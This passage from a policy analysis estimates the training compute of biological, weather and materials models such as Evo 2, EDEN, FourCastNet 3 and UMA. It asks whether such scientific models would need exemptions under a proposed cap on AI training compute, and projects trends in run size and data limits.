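Part of the difference is that 40% utilisation was probably too optimistic. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, timed models with Evo 2's design on sequences of about 16,000 to 1 million letters. At 40 billion parameters, utilisation peaked at 34%, on sequences of 16,000 letters. At that rate the run would take about 37 days. But the developers did most of the training on sequences of 1,024 letters, which these tests did not cover. If utilisation was 25% on those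 sequences and no higher for the rest of the run, the run would take at least 51 days.

Evo 2's design can train faster than a transformer despite lower chip utilisation, because it needs fewer operations. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare every token in a sequence with the others. Evo 2 replaces most attention layers with convolutions, which combine nearby letters, or distant ones with less computation than attention needs. Ku and colleagues found that training was 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than with a transformer they had optimised themselves.

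Training on long sequences would also have taken extra time. After the main training, the developers extended the length of DNA that Evo 2 can handle at once from 8,192 letters to 1 million, so that it could relate distant parts of a genome. They used 200 billion tokens at each of three lengths: about 131,000, 262,000 and 1 million letters. The remaining attention layers do more work per letter as sequences get longer, which the parameter rule leaves out. The developers also had to split each long sequence across several chips, and exchanging data between them took time. But this phase covered only about 6% of the tokens. If each of those tokens took, for illustration, five times as long as an ordinary one, the phase would add about ten days to the 37.

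Ku and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Evo 2, with 6.5 billion and 1.1 billion parameters, which together took about 10^23 FLOP. To choose the design, they trained four models of 7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each, which took roughly another 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The whole cluster could have completed all of these runs in about three days at 34% utilisation. On a smaller group of chips, they would have taken longer but could have run alongside other work.

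That brings the total to about 50 days. The rest of a three-month period could have gone to slower training than the speed tests suggest, unpublished experiments, and interruptions. In a run like this, the chips work in step, so when one fails, the others usually have to wait while engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model. Planned changes can also cause delays. After the first 3 trillion tokens, the developers changed how they marked repetitive DNA in the input. Later they moved to longer sequences, and they tested the model after the extension stages. Without a log of the run, nobody outside the project can tell how much time each of these took. "Several months" may also refer to the project's whole use of the cluster, and the main run may have been much shorter.

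Other biological training runs had similarly low average utilisation, so Evo 2's is less surprising. The Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University trained xTrimoPGLM on 768 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, from January to June 2023. Those chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed, so the run's 6 × 10^23 FLOP is about 18% utilisation. Evo 1 trained for two weeks on 64 GPUs and then two weeks on 128, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. By the parameter rule, each GPU averaged about 54 trillion operations per second, which is 17% of an A100's peak or 5% of an H100's. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since the rule leaves out some of the computation that long sequences require.

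The gap between the calculated 32 days and the reported months could complicate an inspection. An inspector who saw 2,048 H100s in use for three months and assumed 40% utilisation would conclude that an honest laboratory had greatly exceeded its declared total. A dishonest laboratory that really achieved 40% could train Evo 2, spend another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a forbidden model, and blame the extra time on inefficiency.

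### The largest runs of 2026

EDEN, from the British company Basecamp Research, comes closest to Evo 2 in training compute. The company trained it on metagenomic data, which is DNA sequenced directly from samples such as soil or seawater without first growing the organisms. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion training tokens. EDEN is about 30% smaller than Evo 2 but had slightly more training data, and the parameter rule gives about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. According to BestHub's *EDEN Models Leverage a Million Species and 10‑Billion‑Scale Gene Data*, the company used 1,008 H100s. At 40% utilisation they would need about 48 days, although Evo 2's example suggests the real run may have taken longer.

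EDEN is a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 3.1, so it relies more on attention than Evo 2 does. The parameter rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. With EDEN's sequences of 8,192 letters, those comparisons would raise the total by at most about 17%, to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two teams disagree about which design suits DNA. EDEN's developers found that the Llama design made better use of added computation than the convolutional design they tested. Ku and colleagues found the reverse when they compared models with 7 billion parameters. They used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter, so lower is better. A model that guessed evenly among DNA's four letters would score 4. Their chosen mix of layers scored 2.83, while a model with only attention layers scored 3.09. The teams used different data and different versions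 of each design, so both results may be right. If EDEN's developers are right about large models, future genome runs will be even more like training ordinary language models.

ESMFold2, the most prominent protein release of 2026, involved a much smaller training run. Biohub, a nonprofit biomedical research organisation, released it in May. It combines the 6-billion-parameter ESMC model with a structure predictor, which starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. Training ESMC took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The structure predictor was trained on the Protein Data Bank and a database of AlphaFold's predictions, according to Biohub's *ESMFold2 Fast*. Even if training the predictor took as much computation as training AlphaFold 3, the whole system would have needed about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or an eighth of Evo 2's total.

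Some of that computation may date from before 2026, because Biohub's software includes a smaller ESMC model labelled December 2024. Even so, Biohub reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests. EvolutionaryScale found that the 6-billion-parameter ESMC clearly outperformed the best models of its previous generation, the largest of which had 15 billion parameters. Protein models have therefore kept improving without a new record in training size.

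Arc Institute does not appear to have trained a larger successor to Evo 2. When the final paper came out in March 2026, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reported updates to the existing model and described how other researchers were using it. The accompanying press release, *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code* (2026), still called Evo 2 the largest foundation model for biology. The estimates above support that claim if size means training computation, even though EDEN had appeared in January. But the margin could be narrow. With the lower token count for Evo 2 and the full allowance for attention in EDEN, the totals would be about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Evo 2 and 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP for EDEN.

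Evo 2 is therefore the largest biological training run with published details, excluding general-purpose models trained on some biological data. An unpublished run could be larger. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 biological models in its dataset, but it thought it was unlikely to have missed any model far above the trend, because large models attract attention. That argument is weaker for models that companies keep private. Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, designs drugs and has little reason to disclose how much computation its later models used.

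## How much computation do weather, climate and materials models take to train?

Weather and materials models take far less computation to train than the largest biological models. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, the largest of the weather training runs compared below, took roughly 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a nineteenth of Evo 2's total. The two models that Europe's main forecasting centre has most recently documented took less than a tenth as much as FourCastNet 3. In materials science, generating the training data often takes more computation than training the model, because researchers have to simulate atoms on ordinary processors to produce it.

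### How a learned weather model works

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat on a supercomputer in short time steps. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical design. The model takes the world's current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Each of these snapshots covers the globe with about a million grid points, 28 kilometres apart at the equator, and holds 227 values for each point, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs 40 times, using each prediction as input for the next. The whole forecast takes less than a minute on one chip.

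Errors build up in this loop. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast first on single steps and then on chains of up to 12, so that it learned to work from its own imperfect predictions. In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of steps instead. Working for the Chinese company Huawei, they trained four models to predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A five-day forecast takes five steps with the 24-hour model, compared with 20 for a six-hour model.

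Nearly all of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. Past observations did not cover the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF combined the available observations for each 12-hour window with an earlier forecast from a physics-based model to estimate the weather everywhere. The archive goes back to 1959, but developers mostly use data from 1979 onwards.

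Forty years of weather snapshots at six-hour intervals come to only about 58,000, so developers use each one many times. The first stage of training in *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) ran for 2 million steps of 32 examples each, or roughly 1,100 passes through the archive. Each pass was different because GenCast learns by removing random noise from the snapshots, and the noise changes every time. ESM3, by comparison, went through its protein data only two or three times.

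### From chip time to FLOP

The parameter rule does not suit these models, so the estimates here start from the chips. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast for roughly four weeks on 32 TPU v4s, a Google chip that peaks at 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Four weeks is 2.42 million seconds, and at 40% utilisation:

32 × 275 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2.42 × 10^6 ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Most of the other developers also report the chips they used and how long training took. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues trained Microsoft's Aurora on weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). The model behind Google's WeatherNext 2 consists of four separately trained networks (Alet, Price and colleagues, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025).

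ECMWF has a family of models called AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that produces a single forecast. ECMWF trained this version in batches of 16 examples and spread each copy over four GPUs, which implies 64 GPUs if each copy handled one example. A second version produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of it, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* describes the one in operation since 12 May 2026, which produces 51 forecasts four times a day.

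The table also includes *FourCastNet 3* (2025) and *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), which describes HRRRCast, a model for the United States with grid points 3 kilometres apart. All totals assume 40% utilisation, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Parameters | Chips and duration | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | 256 million in four models | 192 V100s, about 15 days per model | 5 × 10^22 |
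| GraphCast (2022) | 36.7 million | 32 TPU v4s, about four weeks | 8.5 × 10^21 |
| GenCast (2023) | 57 million | 32 TPU v5s, about five days | 1 to 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Aurora (2024) | 1.3 billion | 32 A100s, about two and a half weeks | 6 × 10^21 |
| AIFS-CRPS (2024) | 229 million | 128 H100s, about a week | 3 × 10^22 |
| WeatherNext 2 (2025) | 180 million in each of four models | 490 chip-days per model on TPU v5p and v6e | 3 to 6 × 10^22 |
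| FourCastNet 3 (2025) | – | 1,024 H100s for 78 hours, then two shorter stages | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| AIFS Single v1.1 (2025) | – | 64 A100s, about three days | 2 × 10^21 |
| AIFS ENS v2 (2026) | – | 32 GH200s, about a week | 8 × 10^21 |
| HRRRCast (2026) | – | 8 H100s, about six weeks | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The estimates for GenCast and WeatherNext 2 are ranges because the type of chip is uncertain. Google makes two versions of the TPU v5, one more than twice as fast as the other, and Price and colleagues do not specify which they used for GenCast. For WeatherNext 2, Alet and colleagues give a single total for days on the v5p and the v6e, although the v6e is twice as fast.

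The figure for Pangu-Weather is the least certain because it assumes that the V100s did 16-bit arithmetic, for which they peak at 125 trillion operations per second. If they used 32-bit arithmetic, their peak would be only about 16 trillion, and the total would fall to about 6 × 10^21. The training time is less uncertain. Bi and colleagues report about 15 days per model, and *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (2026), a survey, lists 16.

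Actual utilisation may also have been below 40%, as it probably was for Evo 2. Lower utilisation would reduce these totals and widen the gap between weather models and the largest biological ones.

### Why the totals differ, and why some have fallen

Ensemble models usually take more computation to train than models that make one forecast. If a storm could pass north or south of a city, a model trained to minimise its average error predicts a faint smear over both paths. An ensemble model has to produce distinct and realistic storms instead, and one way to teach it is to generate several forecasts from the same starting point and score them together. Lang and colleagues generated only two per example when training AIFS-CRPS, to limit the computation. FourCastNet 3 generated 16. With 16 examples in each batch, that made 256 forecasts per training step, compared with 32 for AIFS-CRPS, which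 helps explain why FourCastNet 3 took about four times as much computation to train.

Developers save a lot of computation by training on a coarse grid first. Price and colleagues trained GenCast for 2 million steps on a grid with points one degree apart, which took three and a half days, and then for 64,000 steps on a grid with 16 times as many points, which took another day and a half. Each fine step took about 13 times as long as a coarse one. Doing all the steps on the fine grid would have taken about seven weeks. Alet and colleagues used the same approach for WeatherNext 2.

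ECMWF's forecasts have improved while its training runs have become smaller. The first AIFS model took about a week to train on 64 A100s, according to *AIFS* (2024). Moldovan and colleagues trained its successor, which forecasts better, in about three days, partly because they dropped one stage of training on multi-step forecasts. The 2026 ensemble model trained for about as long as the 2024 AIFS-CRPS model, on a quarter as many GPUs. Its published schedule also has far fewer multi-step updates, each of which has the model make as many as 12 forecasts in a row.

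Making the networks larger has also brought only small gains in accuracy. Bodnar and colleagues found that Aurora's error on held-out data improved by about 6% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Aurora has 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast but took slightly less computation to train. But compute did limit some earlier projects. Bi and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes through their data because they had reached their compute budget, though they noted that the models were still improving.

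Training computation depends on grid spacing as well as network size. HRRRCast covers only one region, but its grid has 1.9 million points, nearly twice as many as GraphCast's global grid. Its developers had only eight GPUs but ran them for six weeks, so HRRRCast took more computation to train than GraphCast.

### Climate models on national supercomputers

Some weather and climate models have briefly occupied far more hardware than any run in the table. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They forecast up to 90 days ahead, well beyond the usual ten or 15. Training sustained 10.21 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 10,080 nodes of the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, which is unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name. Matching that rate would take about 26,000 H100s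 at 40% utilisation.

*ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for downscaling, which means turning a coarse climate projection into a detailed local map. The model, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has up to 10 billion parameters and reached 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 32,768 GPUs. ORBIT, an earlier Oak Ridge model for forecasting, has 113 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Evo 2.

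These figures are speeds, not the total computation used in training. At the speed Hatanpää and colleagues measured, the machine would match FourCastNet 3's total in a little over three hours and Evo 2's in about two and a half days. But a team can demonstrate that speed in a short test, and a laboratory rarely gives one project its whole supercomputer for days. Neither the speed nor the parameter count shows that AERIS or ORBIT-2 took more computation to train than the models in the table. The tests do show that public laboratories have the machines and software for much larger training runs than weather forecasting has so far required.

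### Materials models

Materials scientists use learned models mainly to propose new materials and to predict how a given arrangement of atoms will behave. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner, 2023) describes a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures and can aim for a desired property, such as strong magnetism. DeepMind's GNoME estimates whether a proposed crystal would be stable. Meta's UMA predicts the energy of almost any group of atoms and the forces on each one, which scientists can use to simulate how the atoms move.

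Chip time is harder to establish for materials models than for weather models, but their training compute can still be roughly bounded. The smallest run was for *MatterGPT* (2024), another generator of crystals, which has about 80 million parameters and was trained on a single NVIDIA 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. Even a month of continuous training on that card would use about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Evo 2's total.

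If MatterGen has 50 million parameters and was trained on 600,000 crystals of 20 atoms each, one pass through the data takes 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the parameter rule, counting each atom as a token. The rule's total for AlphaFold 2 was over a thousand times too low, so its total for MatterGen could be similarly low. Multiplying by a thousand to correct for this, and assuming a thousand passes through the data, gives a generous estimate of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, half as much as GraphCast.

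UMA is the largest of these models. *UniFFBench* (2025), which compares such models with laboratory measurements, reports that UMA was trained on about 500 million atomic structures. It has up to 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure, much as mixture-of-experts language models do. If structures average 60 atoms, the parameter rule gives 9 × 10^18 FLOP for one pass through the data. This is certainly too low, because the network also processes pairs of neighbouring atoms. With AlphaFold's thousandfold correction, one pass would take about 10^22 FLOP, similar to the total for a typical weather model. Several passes could bring UMA's total close to FourCastNet 3's.

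As with weather models, newer materials models are not always larger. *UMA* (2025) reports that its updated small model has lower errors than its medium-sized one on several tests, including one of how crystals vibrate, but the medium-sized model is still better at identifying stable crystals.

### The cost of simulated training data

Weather developers can download ERA5 for free because ECMWF has already paid for the observations and simulations behind it. Materials scientists have no comparable record of real materials. Laboratories have measured the structures of many crystals, but a model like UMA also has to learn the forces on atoms in distorted arrangements that exist only for an instant. Researchers calculate those forces from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons are distributed among the atoms. In standard DFT, doubling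 the number of electrons makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

Meta's *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) shows how much computation a training dataset can take. The dataset contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on about 83 million different molecular systems, some with as many as 350 atoms, and took billions of core-hours to produce. A core-hour is one hour of work by one core of an ordinary processor, and a server processor has dozens of cores. A billion core-hours would keep 100,000 cores busy for almost 14 months. Since the total was in the billions, the calculations must have taken at least about 14 core-hours each on average.

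Counting operations is another way to compare the simulations with training. At peak speed, a typical server core performs perhaps 40 billion 64-bit operations per second, so a billion core-hours is up to 1.4 × 10^23 operations. That is slightly more than the estimate for FourCastNet 3, and Meta used at least two billion core-hours. Real simulations run well below peak speed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that producing the data for a model like UMA can take more arithmetic than training the model. A compute cap would not count the simulations, because they don't change any model's parameters.

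GNoME's developers had to alternate between training the model and running density functional theory (DFT) calculations. In each round, they used the model to pick promising crystals from a large set of candidates, checked them with DFT, and used the results as training data for the next round. A FLOP total for training alone would therefore leave out much of the project's computation.

Once somebody has paid for a dataset, other groups can train on it cheaply. Meta has published OMol25 and OMat24, the latter a collection of about 118 million DFT calculations on materials. *Zatom-2* (2026), a model that generates both molecules and materials, used a public sample of just 1 million structures from OMat24.

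### What hardware each field occupies

Evo 2 and EDEN, the largest genome models, each trained on a thousand or more H100s, the kind of cluster also used to train language models. Most weather developers used 8 to 200 AI chips for between three days and two months. The exception is FourCastNet 3, which trained on 1,024 H100s, but for little more than three days.

Much of the weather work takes place on public machines that many projects share. Moldovan and colleagues trained on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy. FourCastNet 3's developers did most of their training on NVIDIA's own Eos and one stage on Perlmutter, an American public supercomputer. These machines have far more capacity than the runs use. ECMWF's developers found that AIFS could efficiently use at least 2,048 GPUs, 32 times as many as they needed to train its first version.

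Materials science uses few AI chips for training compared with the processors it uses for simulation, and those processors would be of little use to a frontier developer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000 ordinary CPU cores have a combined peak speed of about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly equal to the 16-bit speed of eight H100s. Some recent server processors include circuits for AI arithmetic and would be considerably faster. But DFT calculations are separate jobs that can run in different buildings, so a simulation centre doesn't need the fast connections between machines that a large training run depends on.

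## Would scientific models need an exemption, now or as they grow?

Three published scientific models (ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN) would have needed an exemption under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but none would have under a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The table sorts 22 models (nine for biology, ten for weather and three for materials) by estimated training computation, and UMA's place in that order is the least certain.

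| Training computation | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | 3 | ESM3, Evo 2, EDEN |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 4 | xTrimoPGLM, ProGen3, ESMC, FourCastNet 3 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 7 | AlphaFold 3, Evo 1, Pangu-Weather, AIFS-CRPS, WeatherNext 2, HRRRCast, UMA |
| Below 10^22 | 8 | AlphaFold 2, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora, AIFS Single, AIFS ENS v2, MatterGen, MatterGPT |

All three models above 10^24 FLOP learn from biological sequences. ESM3 exceeds that line by 7%, less than the likely error in the estimate, and a slightly shorter run would have fitted under it. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) puts EDEN's training at up to 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above the 1.6 × 10^24 that the parameter rule gives and close to the total with attention included. EDEN and Evo 2 would each have needed to cut their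 computation roughly in half to fit.

Eleven of the 22 models fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft allows training but requires approval first. For these models, the speed of approval matters more than where the cap is set. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could train ESMC in about a week, so a month's wait for approval would take about four times as long as the training run.

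These 22 models are also larger than most. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most from universities, and the known training totals start at 10^17 FLOP. About a fifth of the models were adapted from existing ones, most often from ESM-2, a family of protein language models from 2022. Adapting a model usually takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it, and training the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 took only about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Few such projects would come near the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

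So for published work, quick approval would help many more projects than a higher ceiling would. A higher ceiling could matter more for the models that drug companies build for their own use. Some of those may be large, but Epoch AI has little information about them. It could also matter more if regulators lowered the cap. A cap of 10^23 FLOP, set to offset two years of better algorithms, would stop seven of the 22 models, including a weather model.

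### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI measured how training computation for biology models has grown, using a dataset of 361 models, 163 of which had computation estimates. It divided those 163 into 66 language models for proteins or DNA and 97 specialised models such as AlphaFold. To track the largest training runs rather than the average, it kept only models that were among the four largest of their kind when published, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of computation over time for each group, allowing the slope to change once.

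Growth in the largest training runs slowed in May 2021 for sequence models and a year later for specialised models. Since then, the largest runs have grown 3.7 times a year for sequence models (range 2.0 to 6.0) and 2.2 times a year for specialised models (range 1.1 to 7.4). Earlier growth was much faster. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that training computation for sequence models had risen 8 to 10 times a year on average over six years. Frontier language models have grown about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the largest biological runs have probably been falling further behind them.

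Eighteen models is a small sample for estimating a trend. When Epoch AI used the ten largest models at each date, its growth estimate for sequence models dropped to 2.7 times a year and the range widened to between 0.7 and 8.3, where a value below 1 would mean that runs are shrinking. The slowdown is also uncertain, because a line with a bend fitted the data better than a straight one but not in every resampled version of the dataset.

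Evo 2, published in February 2025 at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, is the natural starting point for a projection. At 3.7 times a year, the time to reach 10^26 FLOP is:

ln(10^26 ÷ (2.25 × 10^24)) ÷ ln(3.7) ≈ 2.9 years

If the training compute of the largest scientific models grows 3.7 times a year, one would reach the cap in early 2028. The date would be spring 2027 if compute grows 6.0 times a year and summer 2030 if it grows 2.0 times. At 3.7 times a year, some model should already have passed a lower cap of 10^25 FLOP around April 2026.

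The central projection is for a run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, and even the slowest growth in the range would give 8 × 10^24. No published model reached either figure. The largest new biological model of 2026 with a published total was EDEN, which used slightly less computation than Evo 2. ESMC came out in May 2026 with about a tenth of Evo 2's total, but its developers told Benchling's *Behind the Model* that they had built it about a year and a half earlier.

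Projecting from Evo 2 also gives too early a date, because a record-setting model probably lies above the trend. xTrimoPGLM held the record in mid-2023, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the record has risen less than fourfold in the three and a half years since. At that rate, about 1.5 times a year, it would take roughly a decade to reach 10^26 FLOP. One ambitious project could still outpace the trend, since a run using only four and a half times Evo 2's training compute would reach 10^25 FLOP.

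Projections for specialised models are much less useful. AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, took 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If training compute grows 2.2-fold a year, a successor would pass 10^24 FLOP in early 2028, but across the range of growth rates that date could fall anywhere from late 2025 to the 2050s. Epoch AI's trends do not cover weather or materials models. FourCastNet 3's training compute would have to grow eightfold to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the European forecasting centre's training runs have been getting smaller.

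### What holds the runs back

Epoch AI judges that the supply and quality of data limit progress in biology more than computation does, and money does not seem to be the main obstacle either.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed what happens when protein data runs short by training a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard database of about 15 billion amino acids, repeated 13 times. When trained to fill in hidden amino acids, the model began to memorise the database and got worse at predicting new proteins. When trained to predict the next amino acid, it kept learning, but a larger model gained little over a smaller one. Adding proteins from environmental samples, bringing the total to 194 billion amino acids, largely solved both problems.

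The same team trained more than 300 models to find the compute-optimal balance, meaning the split between parameters and training data that gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed number of FLOP. For models that predict the next amino acid, they found:

training tokens ≈ 123 × FLOP^0.422

With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore train a model about four times as large on nearly three times as much data. By this formula, a run of 10^24 FLOP calls for about 1.7 trillion tokens, and one of 10^26 calls for about 11.5 trillion. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the main protein databases together hold at least 600 billion distinct tokens, so the larger run might have to go through them 19 times. These figures are rough because the formula comes from runs of at most 10^21 FLOP, but they suggest that a protein model trained with about 10^26 FLOP would need either far more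 sequences or a way to keep learning from the same ones.

Many new protein sequences resemble old ones. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared how well 14 models of the same design ranked mutations by their measured effects. Each model was trained on a different year's version of a public database, from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy rose overall but fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained a billion sequences in those years. Adding laboratory measurements for a tenth of the mutations helped far more, raising the best model's average rank correlation with the experiments from 0.38 to 0.52 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

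DNA data is more plentiful. If a successor to Evo 2 scaled up its parameters and data by the same factor, a 10^26 FLOP training run would use about 270 billion parameters and 62 trillion letters of DNA. Basecamp Research (2026), the company behind EDEN, plans to collect DNA from over 100 million new species in less than two years, with Anthropic and NVIDIA among its partners. If it succeeds, the data for such a run could exist by 2028.

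Better data may also make large runs more worthwhile. Munsamy and colleagues trained models of three sizes on each of two collections of environmental DNA, one made up mostly of short fragments and the other of fragments more than four times as long. The smallest model did better with the short fragments, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, did better with the long ones, probably because it had the capacity to learn how neighbouring genes relate. Still, Basecamp's technology chief said in Drug Development & Delivery's *Basecamp Research Launches Trillion Gene Atlas to Scale AI-Designed Therapeutics* that "bigger models alone aren't enough".

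Collecting data is slower for models that depend on experiments. DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2 predicts how a change in DNA alters gene activity in particular types of cell. Researchers would like to learn those effects directly from human tissue, but most collections of single-cell data include too few donors (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*).

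Weather models are trained on records of only one atmosphere. The usual training archive holds about 58,000 snapshots and grows by about 1,460 a year, or 2.5%. Developers could use hourly snapshots instead of six-hourly ones, but consecutive hours look much alike. Training on a finer grid or on simulated climates would use more computation, and either could make much larger runs useful.

Materials scientists can produce as much data as they have the computing power to simulate. Meta's OMol25 dataset took at least two billion core-hours to generate, so a dataset ten times as large would occupy a million processor cores for more than two years. Generating that data could delay larger models more than a cap would.

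### Do larger models still work better?

The answer depends on the task. Researchers often use protein language models to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. They compare the probability the model gives the mutated amino acid with the probability it gives the original, and treat a large drop as a sign of harm. They check these predictions against experiments that measure the effects of many mutations in the same protein.

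Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, tested six versions of ESM-2 on 154 such experiments. The version with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. The largest model was overconfident about natural sequences, giving almost every original amino acid a probability near one, so nearly all mutations looked harmful. The smallest model had the opposite fault. For the human protein PTEN, the predictions of the 150-million-parameter version had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, while the smallest and largest versions were both below 0.3.

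*Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also found a peak at 650 million parameters, using 94 human proteins. According to *protein lms* (2026), a review, several families of protein models stop improving at about 1 billion parameters and get worse above 5 billion. By the parameter rule, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train. MIRI's draft would let a laboratory train that model without reporting it.

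*ProtLingo* (2026), however, compared models on mutation effects and other protein properties under one protocol, and the larger models generally scored highest. Hou and colleagues trace the fault to how the probabilities are converted into scores, so large models' results could still improve. A large model may have learned more about a protein than this method can extract.

Scale helped ESMC identify which amino acids touch in the folded protein, a task on which EvolutionaryScale reports "non-diminishing returns". Because touching amino acids tend to evolve together, a model that predicts sequences better should also get better at this task. But better data and methods helped too, as the 600-million-parameter ESMC model performed about as well as an ESM-2 model five times as large.

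Evidence from genome models favours scale but is harder to interpret. The error of the 28-billion-parameter EDEN model was close to what Munsamy and colleagues had projected from smaller versions, so error was still falling with scale about as predicted. Larger EDEN models were also better at designing recombinases, enzymes that can insert long stretches of DNA into a genome. However, the developers had given the larger models far more examples of the task (about 4 million for the largest and 3,300 for the smallest), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of the examples.

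In a similar case, Arc Institute reports that its researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Evo 2 did better than Evo 1, which took less than a hundredth as much computation to train, but Arc Institute thinks the likely reason is the improved network design.

### What science would lose without an exemption

A cap on new training would leave existing models in use. Scientists could keep using Evo 2 and train small models to imitate parts of it. Arc Institute describes one such model, for studying how DNA folds inside the cell, that cut time and memory needs by a factor of 500.

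Much of drug design would also be possible under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP. Biohub used ESMFold2, which was trained with less than a third of that compute, to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of its small binding proteins worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of its antibody-like designs. Biohub says its computational search took days, while finding a candidate ready for preclinical work usually takes three to four years. The candidates would still need years of testing.

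The losses would come from models like EDEN. Munsamy and colleagues gave EDEN a short piece of human DNA as a target and had it design recombinases, enzymes that would insert genes there. It produced working enzymes for all ten disease-related genes they tried, which could eventually lead to a single treatment for patients who have different mutations in the same gene. They also tested 33 antibacterial peptides designed by EDEN, and 32 were active. These are all early candidates that need more work on safety and stability.

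EDEN's training record gives a rough idea of how much worse a cap would have made the model. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the run after about 5 trillion of its 9.7 trillion letters. During training, the developers regularly had the model write recombinases and used other software to predict how well they would fold. An example from the 5-trillion mark scored 74 out of 100 for confidence in its predicted structure, and one from the 9-trillion mark scored 84. The share of designs with high scores rose throughout the run. This comparison probably overstates the effect of a cap, because developers who knew about it would have planned for it, for instance by training a model of about 14 billion parameters on all the data.

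For now, the lack of an exemption would therefore mean only somewhat weaker genome models and perhaps weaker protein generators. These losses would grow in a long pause if new DNA collections made larger runs worthwhile. Weather and materials research would lose little at first if approval for runs under the cap was quick.

General-purpose models already do some of the work that supports these specialised models. Epoch AI built its database by having one language model screen about 34,000 papers and another extract details from those that passed. Arc Institute uses AI agents to find and clean data for training its models of cells. Other agents plan research or run specialised biology tools for scientists, so they add to the value of those tools more than they replace them.

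There is less evidence on whether a general model could replace a genome model outright. In a study that Arc Institute describes, Evo 2 was better than Qwen3 language models of similar size at picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Frontier models are much larger than those Qwen3 models and might do better. Under a cap, scientists could keep using existing general-purpose models but would lose whatever the next ones could have done for research. An exemption limited to scientific models would not restore that.

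## How many chips and engineers would exempted scientific training keep busy?

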